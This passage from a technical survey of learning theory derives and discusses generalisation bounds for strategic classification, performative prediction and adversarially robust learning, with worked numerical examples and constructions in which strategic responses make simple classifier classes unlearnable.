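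The linear part is at most $BX/\sqrt n$, by the calculation for bounded weights. In the other part only the norm of $w$ matters. If heads outnumber tails, the best choice is the largest norm, $B$, and if tails outnumber heads it is $w=0$. So this part equals

$$\frac{u_*B}n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\max\Big\{0,\sum_i\sigma_i\Big\}=\frac{u_*B}{2n}\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big|\sum_i\sigma_i\Big|\le\frac{u_*B}{2\sqrt n}.$$

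The hinge loss can exceed 1, which the theorem does not allow. Capping it at 1 solves this, because the capped loss is still at least the strategic 0–1 loss and never above the hinge loss, and it keeps the Lipschitz constant 1. The contraction rule and the standard theorem then give, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all such $w$,

$$L_{\mathrm{str}}(w)\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max\big\{0,1-y_i(\langle w,x_i\rangle+u_*\|w\|_*)\big\}+\frac{B(2X+u_*)}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

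Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld state the bound with a larger sampling term, and with $4X$ in place of $2X$ because they start from a looser estimate for linear scores.

The term $Bu_*/\sqrt n$ is their correction to the proof of Levanon and Rosenfeld, which they report had dropped the part of the complexity that comes from the shift. Dropping it would be right if all weight vectors had the same norm, because the shift would then add the same number to every score, and its contribution would average to zero over the random signs. But when norms can be anywhere between 0 and $B$, the shift works like an intercept that can take any value from 0 to $u_*B$, and a well-chosen intercept helps the scores match the signs when more of them are positive than negative.

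The error was small. For $B=5$, $X=1$ and $u_*=0.2$, meaning people can move by a fifth of the length of the longest feature vector, the linear part of the bound is 0.10 at $n=10{,}000$ examples. The missing part is 0.01 and the sampling term is 0.012. The correction raises the margin from 0.112 to 0.122 and does not change the $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

### A limited choice of alternatives

The linear case works because a shifted linear classifier is still linear, a property most classes lack. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, limit the applicants' options instead of assuming anything about the shape of the classifiers. They draw a graph with an arrow from $x$ to every $x'$ that a person with features $x$ could present, and assume that at most $k$ arrows leave any $x$. A loan applicant, for example, might open another card, change jobs or ask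 for a higher credit limit.

Counting labellings shows why such a response does little harm. On $n$ applicants, everything depends on how the classifier labels their original features and their alternatives, at most $(k+1)n$ points in all. By Sauer's lemma a class of VC dimension $d$ labels these points in at most $(e(k+1)n/d)^d$ ways, so it produces at most that many patterns of decisions after the response. Massart's lemma then gives

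$$\mathfrak R_n(F_{\mathrm{str}})\le\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln\big(e(k+1)n/d\big)}{2n}}.$$

The bound depends on the number of alternatives open to each person, $k$, only through a logarithm. For $d=10$ and ten thousand applicants, giving everyone five alternatives raises the complexity term $2\mathfrak R_n$ from 0.126 to 0.139. Cohen and colleagues state the result in terms of VC dimension, which rises from $d$ to at most about $d\log(kd)$, so every learnable class stays learnable if $k$ is finite.

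They also show that for some classes the factor $\log k$ is unavoidable. For example, suppose three applicants each have eight alternatives of their own, numbered 1 to 8, and there are eight classifiers, also numbered 1 to 8. Each number is written with three binary digits, with 000 for 8. Classifier $j$ approves alternative $j$ of applicant $i$ if the $i$-th digit of $j$ is 1, and rejects everything else. No two of these classifiers approve the same point, so the class has VC dimension 1, and on the original features every classifier rejects all three applicants. After the applicants respond, classifier 5 (101) approves applicants 1 and 3, and the eight classifiers together produce all eight patterns of decisions. The complexity on these three people therefore rises from 0 to 1/2, its maximum.

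### Classes and costs that have a formula

An applicant who can change a reported income by any amount up to a thousand dollars has infinitely many alternatives, so the bound for graphs, which needs a finite $k$, is useless. Some other restriction has to replace the finite $k$, because *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) gives a class of VC dimension 1 on the number line that stops being learnable when everyone can move a fixed distance.

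The positive results cover classes and costs that can be defined by a formula. The formula may use real numbers, arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials, logarithms, "and", "or", "not", "there is" and "for all". Such a formula can define a linear classifier, or the condition that $x'$ lies within distance 1 of $x$. It can also define the classifier that results after people respond, because that classifier approves $x$ exactly when there is an $x'$ within reach of $x$ that the original classifier approves.

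Formulas of this kind can't describe very wild sets. For credit scores, "there is a score $s'$ with $|s'-s|\le30$ and $s'\ge t$" means the same as "$s\ge t-30$", in which the words "there is" no longer appear. Alfred Tarski proved that one can always remove them in this way if the formula uses only polynomials. With exponentials that is no longer true in general, but a later theorem in mathematical logic still limits the number of labellings. If the class has $p$ adjustable parameters, the strategic classifiers label $n$ people in at most $Cn^p$ ways, where $C$ depends on the formulas. Massart's lemma turns this into

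$$\mathfrak R_n(F_{\mathrm{str}})\le\sqrt{\frac{p\ln n+\ln C}{2n}}.$$

The complexity therefore tends to zero, and Filmus and colleagues conclude that the strategic class is learnable. Their proof gives no numerical bound for a given sample size, because it shows only that $C$ is finite and gives no way to compute it. They obtain more explicit bounds under stricter conditions. If the formulas for the class and for the reachable points are built from polynomials without "there is" or "for all", the strategic VC dimension is at most of order $p^2l\log D$, where $l$ is the number of features and $D$ measures the number and degree of the polynomials. For formulas with exponentials that use only "there is", they also obtain bounds that are computable in principle.

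The framework covers polynomial classifiers, decision trees with polynomial tests and neural networks with common activation functions. It also covers costs based on most familiar distances, including some between probability distributions. Costs may vary from person to person as long as a formula describes how, as in a worked example of linear classifiers with two features, where the second feature is also the distance that a person can move. By the same theorem, no formula of this kind can describe the personal norms in the infinite example of Sundaram and colleagues. The framework excludes anything that oscillates for ever, such as rules that take the sign of $\sin(wx)$.

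### Mixtures that people respond to

All these bounds are for single classifiers. Whether they extend to mixtures depends on when the lender draws a classifier from the mixture. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian, 2024) compares the standard model, in which people know only each classifier's probability when they respond, with a transparent model, in which the learner draws a classifier and announces it before they respond.

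Suppose a lender puts equal weight on cut-offs of 650 and 700, and approval is worth the effort of raising a score by 30 points. In the transparent model, an applicant at 630 moves to 650 if the lender announces 650 and stays put if it announces 700, so the chance of approval is 1/2. In the standard model, a score of 650 gives only a 1/2 chance of approval, which is worth the effort of 15 points. Reaching 650 takes 20 points, so the applicant stays at 630 and never gets a loan.

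In the transparent model, a mixture's loss is the average of its components' strategic losses, so by the convex-hull rule the mixtures have the same complexity as $F_{\mathrm{str}}$. Diana and colleagues use this linearity to extend a game from Agarwal and colleagues' work on fair classification to people who respond. In that game, one player chooses a classifier and the other chooses Lagrange multipliers.

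In the standard model, a mixture's loss is not the weighted average of its classifiers' losses. If the applicant at 630 would repay, the mixture's loss on that applicant is 1 as long as the weight on 650 is at most 2/3. When the weight rises just above 2/3, the move becomes worthwhile and the loss drops to about 1/3. The class of mixture losses therefore needs its own complexity bound, a problem that Geary and Gouk studied.

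### What the learner has to know

A lender can compute $\hat L_{\mathrm{str}}$ only with a model of how people respond. If the model is wrong, the theorem still holds, but for the wrong risk. Let $\hat\Delta$ be the modelled response, $\Delta$ the real one, and $\hat F_{\mathrm{str}}$ the strategic loss class under the model. Then

$$L_{\mathrm{str}}(h)\le\hat L_{\mathrm{str}}^{\hat\Delta}(h)+2\,\mathfrak R_n(\hat F_{\mathrm{str}})+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}+P\big(h(\Delta_h(x))\ne h(\hat\Delta_h(x))\big).$$

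The last term is the share of people whose decision the model gets wrong, and more data does not reduce it. Cohen and colleagues use a similar inequality, in which the last term is the share of people for whom the model has the wrong list of alternatives.

Suppose the lender wants to approve everyone with a score of 650 or more and believes that applicants can add 30 points, so it publishes a cut-off of 680. If applicants can actually add 50 points, the lender approves everyone from 630 up. If 6% of applicants have scores between 630 and 650, the model is wrong about 6% of the decisions. If two thirds of those applicants default, the risk is 2 percentage points higher than the lender estimates, at any sample size.

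Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld show that for any two costs that weight the features differently, however slightly, there is a distribution on which each cost has a perfect classifier, but any classifier that is perfect under one cost does badly under the other. The error can be 50% in both directions. This worst case places approved and rejected people in two thin layers on either side of the boundary, so a small mistake about how far people can move puts a whole layer on the wrong side. The paper also works out a milder case, with two equally common groups whose features are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ around means $4\sigma$ apart. The best classifier errs on 2.3% of people. A learner who misjudges by $\sigma$ how far people can move from one group towards the other has an error of 8%, and one who misjudges it by $2\sigma$ has an error of 25%. Assuming the worst about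 gaming doesn't help, because a bar that is too high shuts out qualified people who can't reach it.

Results on real data have been more encouraging. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their cost function was only roughly right, and there was sometimes more gaming and sometimes less than the model predicted. Their classifier still beat a standard one, even when there was little gaming.

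A learner who is unsure how people will respond can look for a classifier that works for a whole set of possible responses. The bound for the strategic hinge loss depends on the cost only through $\|w\|_*$, so it holds simultaneously for every cost under which $\|w\|_* \le B$. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld use this to find the classifier with the lowest worst-case strategic hinge loss over a set of costs. Cohen and colleagues start from a finite list of candidate graphs and learn the right one by experiment. For each new person, the learner approves every set of features except the person's own, which makes the person reveal one alternative. Few lenders could afford this experiment, because it approves nearly everyone. The method then selects a pair with the fewest alternatives from the graphs and classifiers that fit all observations. If the list contains the true graph and some classifier makes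 no errors, the extra data needed grow roughly like $k$ times the logarithm of the list's length.

### Performative prediction

In strategic classification, people change their features but keep their labels. Perdomo and colleagues proposed a more general framework in 2020, performative prediction, in which deploying a classifier $h$ turns the population $\mathcal D$ into another population $\mathcal D(h)$. The performative risk is the risk of $h$ on $\mathcal D(h)$. Anything about the population may change, including the labels, as when a navigation app fills an empty road by sending drivers to it.

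The standard theorem needs a loss that the learner can compute on the training examples, and the learner has no such loss when the map from $h$ to $\mathcal D(h)$ is unknown. Two maps can give the same population before deployment and completely different populations afterwards, in which case no sample from $\mathcal D$ can distinguish them. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025) prove in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* that learning is impossible if the shift is arbitrary but possible for some shifts of known form.

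In the main case, the features stay the same and the chance of each label shifts with the prediction. If someone's chance of label 1 was $q$, it becomes $a_1q+a_2$ after the prediction 1 and $a_3q+a_4$ after the prediction −1. One example is a diagnosis that affects the patient's outcome. The prediction 1 means that a disease will progress, and patients who hear it become so anxious that a share $a$ of those who would have recovered get worse, so $a_1=1-a$, $a_2=a$, $a_3=1$ and $a_4=0$. Because the constants are known, the learner can score each prediction by its expected loss after the shift, using only the label from before deployment.

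| Prediction | Label before deployment | Ordinary loss | Expected loss after the shift | Diagnosis with $a=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | $1-a_1-a_2$ | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | $1-a_2$ | 0.8 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | $a_3+a_4$ | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | $a_4$ | 0 |

A false alarm has a loss of 0.8, because one in five false alarms comes true. The average of these losses over the training data is an unbiased estimate of the performative risk, and each lies between 0 and 1, so the standard theorem applies. On any one example, the losses of the two predictions differ by at most 1, so by the contraction rule the complexity of the losses is at most half that of the classifiers, which is its value in ordinary classification. Kirev and colleagues prove a bound of this kind and conclude that every class that is learnable without the shift is learnable with it. The constants have to be at least approximately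 right, as does a lender's estimate of the cost of gaming.

In most work on performative prediction, the learner doesn't need a known map because it deploys models repeatedly. It retrains on the population that the last model produced, aiming for a stable model, which is the best choice for the population it brings about. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), the initial results gave efficient ways to find stable models only if the population changed in a very regular way with the model, and later proofs of convergence still required some form of continuity. The paper gives an efficient method for several important classes of predictors without requiring continuity.

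*Performative Learning Theory* (2026) bounds the excess risk when deployment affects both the sample and the population. The bound has one term for sampling error, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, and another that depends on the number of rounds of deployment. Excess risk here is measured against the best alternative model for the population that the final model has produced. A lender whose harsh terms push borrowers into default could therefore have low excess risk, because its predictions of default would be accurate, even though milder terms would have led to fewer defaults.

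## Proved bounds and measured gaps under adversarial perturbation

An adversary wants a wrong prediction, whereas an applicant who games a lender wants approval whatever the true label is. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues discovered that a neural network can mislabel an image after changes too small for a person to see. In the usual threat model, the adversary studies the trained classifier and then moves each input by up to a fixed distance $\varepsilon$. The distance is usually the maximum norm, so every feature (in an image, every pixel value) may change by up to $\varepsilon$.

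This is another classifier-dependent response, and the same device handles it. For each loss function $f$ in the class $F$, let

$$\tilde f(x,y)=\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}f(x',y)$$

be the adversarial loss, and let the adversarial loss class $\tilde F$ contain $\tilde f$ for every $f\in F$. As Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, point out, the adversarial losses have the same range as the original ones, so the standard bound holds with $\mathfrak R_n(\tilde F)$ as the complexity. It limits the robust gap, which is the expected adversarial loss on new data minus the average adversarial loss on the training data. What remains is to find out how large $\mathfrak R_n(\tilde F)$ is.

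### Linear classifiers

For a linear score $\langle w,x\rangle$, labels $\pm1$ and a loss that falls as the margin rises, the adversary's best move is to make the margin as small as possible. It can do this one feature at a time. Changing feature $j$ by up to $\varepsilon$ changes the margin $y\langle w,x\rangle$ by at most $\varepsilon|w_j|$, and the adversary gets the full reduction by moving against the sign of $yw_j$. Adding up over the features gives

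$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}y\langle w,x'\rangle=y\langle w,x\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_1,$$

where the $\ell_1$ norm $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The shift has the same form as the one for strategic applicants, except that the adversary pushes each example towards its wrong side and applicants always push upwards.

By the contraction rule, we only need to bound the complexity of these shifted margins. Their unshifted part has the complexity of ordinary linear scores. By the same calculation as for the strategic hinge loss, the shift adds at most $\varepsilon A/(2\sqrt n)$, where $A$ is the largest $\ell_1$ norm that the class allows. If the class limits the Euclidean length, $\|w\|_2\le W$, then $A=W\sqrt d$ for $d$ features, reached when all the weights have equal size, and the shift adds at most $\varepsilon W\sqrt d/(2\sqrt n)$. If the class limits the $\ell_1$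 norm instead, $\|w\|_1\le W$, then $A=W$ and the added term does not depend on $d$. The bound of Yin and colleagues has twice this constant. Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, independently found the bound with the constant given here.

With $W=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$, ten thousand examples and feature vectors of norm at most 10, the ordinary complexity is at most 0.10. The adversary adds at most 0.014 with 784 features, but at most 0.14 with 78,400 features and the same limit on the norm, which is more than the ordinary part. Under the constraint $\|w\|_1\le1$, it adds at most 0.0005 in both cases.

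The $\ell_1$ constraint removes the dimension from the bound, but it does so by excluding classifiers that spread their weight over many features. It therefore helps when a few features are enough. A vector of Euclidean length 1 with equal weights on $k$ features has $\ell_1$ norm $\sqrt k$, so if a good classifier needs all 784 features equally, the limit on the $\ell_1$ norm has to be $\sqrt{784} = 28$, and the 0.014 comes back.

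Yin and colleagues also prove that the dimension term is unavoidable. Reversing all the coins and replacing $w$ by $-w$ turns the shift $-\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ into $+\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ and leaves the expected supremum unchanged. Averaging the two versions cancels the shift, and since an average of suprema is at least the supremum of the average, the adversarial complexity is at least the ordinary one. A similar average cancels the scores and keeps the shift, so the adversarial complexity is also at least the contribution of the shift alone, which contains the dimension term. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) works out the constants, and the resulting upper bound is at most $1+\sqrt2\approx2.4$ times the true complexity.

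Awasthi and colleagues also cover other norms. If the adversary moves inputs by a Euclidean distance of at most $\varepsilon$ and the class limits the Euclidean length of $w$ to $W$, the extra term is $\varepsilon W/(2\sqrt n)$ in any dimension. So the $\sqrt d$ largely reflects the strength of the maximum-norm adversary, which can move the input a Euclidean distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ by changing every feature by $\varepsilon$.

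A lower bound on the complexity of a class does not give a lower bound on the gap of the classifier that training selects. According to a result of Cullina and colleagues, cited by Yin and colleagues, the VC dimension of linear classifiers does not rise under attack. A 2018 example by Schmidt and colleagues is better evidence that robustness makes generalisation harder. It has two classes whose features are normally distributed in $d$ dimensions. A constant number of training examples is enough to learn an ordinary classifier, while a robust one needs on the order of $\sqrt d$.

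### Experiments with handwritten digits

Yin and colleagues tested both predictions on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained linear classifiers on only 1,000 images, to make the gap easier to see, and computed the worst perturbation exactly at every step. They ran each setting 10 times, drawing a new random sample of images each time. The robust gap shrank as they increased the penalty on the $\ell_1$ norm.

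To test the effect of dimension, they dropped the penalty and made two more versions of the data. One replaced each 2 × 2 block of pixels with a single pixel, leaving 196 features. The other replaced each pixel with four pixels of half its value, giving 3,136 features. Both changes preserve the Euclidean length of every image, so the bound on the ordinary complexity stays the same, while the adversary's term doubles with each increase in dimension, in the ratio 14 to 28 to 56. The measured gap also grew with the dimension.

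The result is in the predicted direction, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of dimension. Enlarging an image halves its pixel values while $\varepsilon$ stays fixed, so the perturbation to each pixel can be twice as large relative to the pixel's value. If $\varepsilon$ were halved too, the adversary would have no more power over the enlarged images than over the originals. Yin and colleagues also trained a four-layer network on all of MNIST, and a stronger $\ell_1$ penalty again went with a smaller robust gap.

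### Why the usual argument fails for networks

The most common way to bound the complexity of a network is to remove its layers one at a time, starting from the top. A network with $l$ layers computes $W_l\,\rho(g(x))$, where $g$ is a network with $l-1$ layers, $W_l$ is a matrix of weights and $\rho$ acts on each coordinate, typically as $\max(0,t)$ (the "ReLU"). On fixed training points, the best $W_l$ is aligned with the signed sum of the vectors $\rho(g(x_i))$ and contributes a factor $M_l$, the limit on its norm. A form of the contraction rule then removes $\rho$ and introduces a factor of 2. This leaves the complexity of networks with $l-1$ layers on the same points, and the same steps can be repeated for the next layer.

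With an adversary, the points are no longer the same. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, attribute the problem to the inner maximum, which picks the worst point for the whole network. Removing the top layer leaves a smaller network $g$ evaluated at points chosen against the full network, but the adversarial complexity of the smaller networks involves points chosen against $g$. This happens even in a network with one input, one hidden unit $\max(0,x)$ and an output weight of $+1$ or $-1$. The adversary lowers the score by decreasing $x$ if the output weight is $+1$ and increasing it if the weight is $-1$, so the hidden unit alone doesn't determine which way $x$ should move.

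A formula for the worst perturbation avoided the difficulty for linear classifiers. Neural networks generally have no such formula, and finding their worst perturbation is a hard optimisation problem.

### Bounds on a surrogate loss

Khim and Loh avoid the difficult maximum over perturbations by replacing the adversarial loss with a larger loss, using what they call the tree transform. An input affects a network's output along many paths, each passing through one unit per layer, and the tree transform lets the adversary use a different perturbation for every path. The adversary could still use the same perturbation for all of them, so the new loss is never below the adversarial loss. The worst perturbation on each path now has a formula, as it does for a linear classifier, and the argument that removes layers works again. The resulting bound is of the same order as the bound without an adversary.

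For networks with one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues use a semidefinite relaxation, which replaces a maximum that is hard to compute with an upper bound that can be computed efficiently. If the $\ell_1$ norm of the first layer is at most $b_1$ and a norm of the second layer is at most $b_2$, the adversary adds $2\varepsilon b_1b_2/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ to the margin bound, where $\gamma$ is the margin. As with linear classifiers, this term does not depend on the dimension because of the $\ell_1$ constraint.

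Awasthi and colleagues object that it is unclear what such guarantees imply for the original network, and Xiao and colleagues go further and say that they cannot bound the robust gap. Writing the inequality out shows what is missing. If $\hat f$ is the surrogate loss and $\hat F$ its class, then

$$L(\tilde f)-\hat L_n(\tilde f)\le\big[\hat L_n(\hat f)-\hat L_n(\tilde f)\big]+2\,\mathfrak R_n(\hat F)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

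The bracket is the amount by which the surrogate overstates the adversarial loss on the training data, and more data need not reduce it. For example, a surrogate that equals 1 for every network and example has complexity 0 and is never below the adversarial loss, but it gives no information about the gap. More realistically, if a network's robust training error is 10%, its surrogate training error is 60% and the last two terms add up to 5 points, then the robust risk is at most 65%, and the inequality allows a robust gap of up to 55 points.

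So the criticism is right about the gap. It matters less to someone who only wants a guarantee on new data, since 65% is a valid limit on the robust risk and the user can compute the surrogate training error of the semidefinite relaxation, unlike the true training error. Gao and Wang's 2021 proposal gives no such guarantee, because it uses the loss under an attack that takes a single step along the gradient. The worst attack can cause a larger loss, so a bound on the single-step loss does not limit the robust risk.

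### Bounds on the adversarial loss itself

Awasthi and colleagues bound the adversarial complexity directly for networks with one hidden layer. Let the network have $d$ inputs and $m$ hidden units, let the $\ell_1$ norm of each unit's weights be at most $W$ and that of the output weights at most $\Lambda$, and let no input value exceed $X$. For maximum-norm perturbations and ReLU units, the complexity is at most

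$$\frac{W\Lambda(X+\varepsilon)}{\sqrt n}\Big(1+\sqrt{d(m+1)\ln36}\Big).$$

The root is roughly the square root of the number of weights, which makes the bound large. For 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and ten thousand examples, the complexity bound is about $5.3\,W\Lambda(X+\varepsilon)$. Awasthi and colleagues consider this dependence a weakness and offer an alternative bound based on a count of which hidden units are active at the worst perturbation of each training example. The alternative can be free of $d$ and $m$, but they show that the count is small only under further assumptions.

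For deep networks Xiao and colleagues give what they describe as the first bound on the adversarial complexity itself. Its main step is short. Take two networks with losses $h_1$ and $h_2$ on some example, and suppose that $h_1$ has the larger adversarial loss, which it reaches at the point $x_1$. Then

$$\tilde h_1-\tilde h_2=h_1(x_1)-\max_{x'}h_2(x')\le h_1(x_1)-h_2(x_1).$$

The ordinary losses at $x_1$ differ by at least as much as the adversarial losses do. If two networks have nearly equal weights, their ordinary losses are close at every point the adversary can reach, so their adversarial losses are close too, and nobody needs to know where the worst points are. Xiao and colleagues therefore cover the possible weights of each layer with a fine grid, which reduces the class to finitely many networks, and finish by chaining. For two labels, Euclidean perturbations, ReLU units and a loss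 with Lipschitz constant $K$, the complexity is at most

$$\frac{24K(B+\varepsilon)}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{P\ln(3l)}\;\prod_{j=1}^lM_j,$$

where $P$ is the number of weights, $B$ limits the length of the inputs and $M_j$ limits the Frobenius norm of layer $j$, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. They also construct a case in which the complexity is at least of order $(B+\varepsilon)\prod_jM_j/\sqrt n$. The product of norms is therefore unavoidable for this class, while the factor $\sqrt{P\ln(3l)}$ may come only from counting grid points.

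### How large the robust gap is

Nearly all the measurements use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, 50,000 of which are training images. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss and, if the step leaves the permitted region, moves back into it.

| Networks on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy in training | Robust accuracy in testing | Gap in points |
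|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet of Madry and colleagues, cited by Yin and colleagues | 96% | 47% | 49 |
| Work of 2020 and 2021, cited by Xiao and colleagues | about 80% | about 60% | about 20 |
| VGG-19, trained by Xiao and colleagues | 99.98% | 41.08% | 58.90 |

The better methods of 2020 and 2021 thus left a gap of about 20 points, partly by fitting the training data less closely. The gap can still be large when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, as with the VGG-19 network that Xiao and colleagues trained and tested against changes of up to 8/255 of the pixel range. On unperturbed images, that network had a gap of 26.34 points, compared with 10.45 for the same architecture with ordinary training. The ordinarily trained network had a robust gap of zero, but only because the attack fooled it on every image in the training and test sets.

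These figures depend on the attack. PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so it can understate the robust error on both the training and test sets, and the true gap could be larger or smaller than the measured one. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) measures the gap with ten steps of PGD and uses AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks, to estimate worst-case accuracy on the test set.

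Other 2026 papers still treat the gap as an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes robust overfitting, in which further adversarial training lowers the robust training loss but worsens robust test performance. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares networks at their most robust point in training with the same networks at the end. The networks still correctly classified unperturbed versions of the images that had lost robustness in between, which suggests that the networks had kept the useful features but also memorised noise that an adversary can exploit.

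### Whether any computed bound comes near it

The Rademacher bounds are far larger than these gaps. For VGG networks on CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues report values above $10^9$, where anything above 1 is vacuous. They attribute this to the product of norms, but the other factors alone are already too large. Their multi-class bound has the constant $48/\gamma$ in place of $24K$. A network cannot stretch an input by more than the product of its norms, so $B\prod_jM_j$ must exceed $\gamma/\sqrt2$ for even one training image to have a margin above $\gamma$. (If none does, the empirical term of the bound is already 1.) The complexity term, with its factor of 2, is then at least $67\sqrt{P\ln(3l)/n}$. A fully connected network of two or more layers on CIFAR-10 has at least 3,072 weights, one for each input value, which makes the term at least 22. Whatever the weights, the bound cannot fall below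 1 with fewer than about 25 million training images.

Xiao and colleagues use the bound to explain why some gaps are larger than others. Across 88 trained models, adversarial training generally gave a larger product of norms, relative to the margin, than ordinary training, and networks with larger products tended to have larger gaps. Raising the weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, reduced both the product and the gap, up to a point, but it also raised the training error. At the strongest setting, the gap was small only because the network did no better than guessing, misclassifying 90% of images in both training and testing.

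They explain the rest of the gap less well. The same VGG-19 network has a gap of 26 points without an adversary and 59 with one, and they attribute the difference to the larger constant in the adversarial bound. Most of the increase in that constant comes from a factor for the network's width, which their proof needs but the best proofs for ordinary losses avoid. *S2O* (2026), which presents a method of adversarial training, relies on a 2023 bound by some of the same researchers, in which the adversary only changes $B$ to $B+\varepsilon$. For pixel values up to 1 and $\varepsilon=8/255$, this change raises the bound by about 3% at equal margins, while the measured gap more than doubles.

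Bounds below 1 do exist for other kinds of classifier. Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, computed the first such bounds on robust risk, for MNIST and CIFAR-10 with Euclidean perturbations. Their classifier is a mixture of networks. Each network labels many copies of the input, with added noise of standard deviation $\sigma_x$, and returns the most common label. In the bound, an image counts as an error unless the right label is common enough to rule out any successful perturbation of length up to $R$. For $\sigma_x=0.5$ and $R=0.25$, at least 69% of the copies must get the right label. The adversary attacks each network after it is drawn from the mixture, so the loss is linear in the mixture and a PAC-Bayesian bound applies.

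This treatment of doubtful images makes the loss a surrogate again. The result bounds the robust risk of a smoothed mixture, not the generalisation gap of a single network such as VGG-19. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) had earlier also obtained bounds below 1, but for the average loss over random perturbations, which can be low even when the worst perturbation always fools the classifier.

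## Constructed examples in which a response breaks the bound

The standard theorem holds for every loss class that does not depend on the data, so no response can make it false. But a response can give a simple class of classifiers a strategic loss class of complexity 1/2, the highest possible value, and then the theorem no longer limits the gap. Constructed examples show that it takes little to cause this, and they also refute two theorems whose bounds use the complexity under one fixed response at a time.

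### A simple class that becomes unlearnable

Let $N$ people stand on a line at the points $1+\frac13,\,2+\frac13,\dots,N+\frac13$, each able to move by up to 1/3 at no cost. Filmus and colleagues define one classifier $f_S$ for every subset $S$ of the numbers 1 to $N$. It accepts only the points

$$i+x_S\quad\text{for } i\in S,\qquad\text{where } x_S=\sum_{j\in S}10^{-j}.$$

The decimal places of $x_S$ encode the set $S$. For $S=\{1,3\}$, $x_S$ is 0.101, so the classifier accepts 1.101 and 3.101 and rejects everything else.

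On ordinary data, this class has VC dimension 1. The decimals identify $S$, so no two classifiers accept the same point. Labelling two points in all four ways would require one classifier that accepts both and another that accepts only the first, but then both classifiers would accept the first point. Every classifier rejects everyone at their original positions, so the Rademacher complexity there is 0.

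When people can respond, person $i$ can reach every point from $i$ to $i+\frac23$. This includes $i+x_S$, since $x_S$ is always below 0.112, but every other point that $f_S$ accepts is out of reach. Person $i$ is therefore approved exactly when $i$ belongs to $S$. The $2^N$ classifiers now produce all $2^N$ patterns of decisions, so the VC dimension rises from 1 to $N$, and the complexity on a sample of different people rises from 0 to 1/2.

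This version works for one number of people and one distance. The main negative theorem of Filmus and colleagues gives a single class of VC dimension 1 whose strategic VC dimension is infinite for every distance $r>0$ that people can move. They place infinitely many constructions side by side on the line, one for every number of people and every range of distances from $2^{-m-1}$ to $2^{-m}$. Each person in a construction has their own interval, and each classifier of that construction accepts one point in it. That point is less than $2^{-m-1}$ from the person if the classifier should approve them, and more than $2^{-m}$ away if not. No two classifiers accept the same point, so the VC dimension is still 1. Any distance $r$ falls into one of the ranges, and for that range there are groups of every size that the strategic classifiers can label in every possible way.

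No method can learn such a class. Suppose the strategic classifiers can label some set of $2n$ people in every way, and coin flips decide these people's labels. Some classifier in the class then makes no errors after people respond. A learner with $n$ examples has seen at most half of these people and can only guess the others' labels, so its average risk is at least 1/4.

Encoding the approved people in each classifier's decimals may look like a trick, so Filmus and colleagues add an example with a short formula and a single whole-number parameter $a$. For every whole number $y\ne0$, classifier $a$ accepts only one point in the interval from $y$ to $y+1$, namely $y+\{\sqrt2\,ay\}$, where $\{t\}$ is the fractional part of $t$. Because $\sqrt2$ is irrational, no two classifiers accept the same point. A person at $b+\frac12$ who can move a distance $r<\frac12$ gets approval when $\{\sqrt2\,ab\}$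 lies within $r$ of $\frac12$. If the positions $b_1,b_2,\dots$ grow fast enough, each new fractional part runs through its whole range while the earlier ones barely change, so for any pattern of decisions, some $a$ produces it. The fractional part repeats its pattern forever, and the conditions in their positive theorems exclude such repetition.

### Earlier constructions

The coding idea comes from work on adversaries. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, take $m$ inputs too far apart to share a perturbation and label them all +1. For every string of $m$ bits they build a classifier that predicts +1 everywhere except at one point near each input whose bit is 1. No two classifiers share such a point, so the VC dimension is at most 1. An adversary who knows the classifier moves each input to the nearby point that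 the classifier gets wrong, if there is one, so the adversarial loss class can produce every pattern of losses on the $m$ inputs.

The consequences for learning are milder than in the strategic case. Every label in this example is +1, so the classifier that predicts +1 everywhere is perfectly robust, although it may not belong to the class. Montasser and colleagues prove more generally that, for every class of finite VC dimension and every adversary, some method comes close to the best robust risk in the class if it may return a classifier from outside the class. The number of examples it needs is sometimes exponential in the VC dimension.

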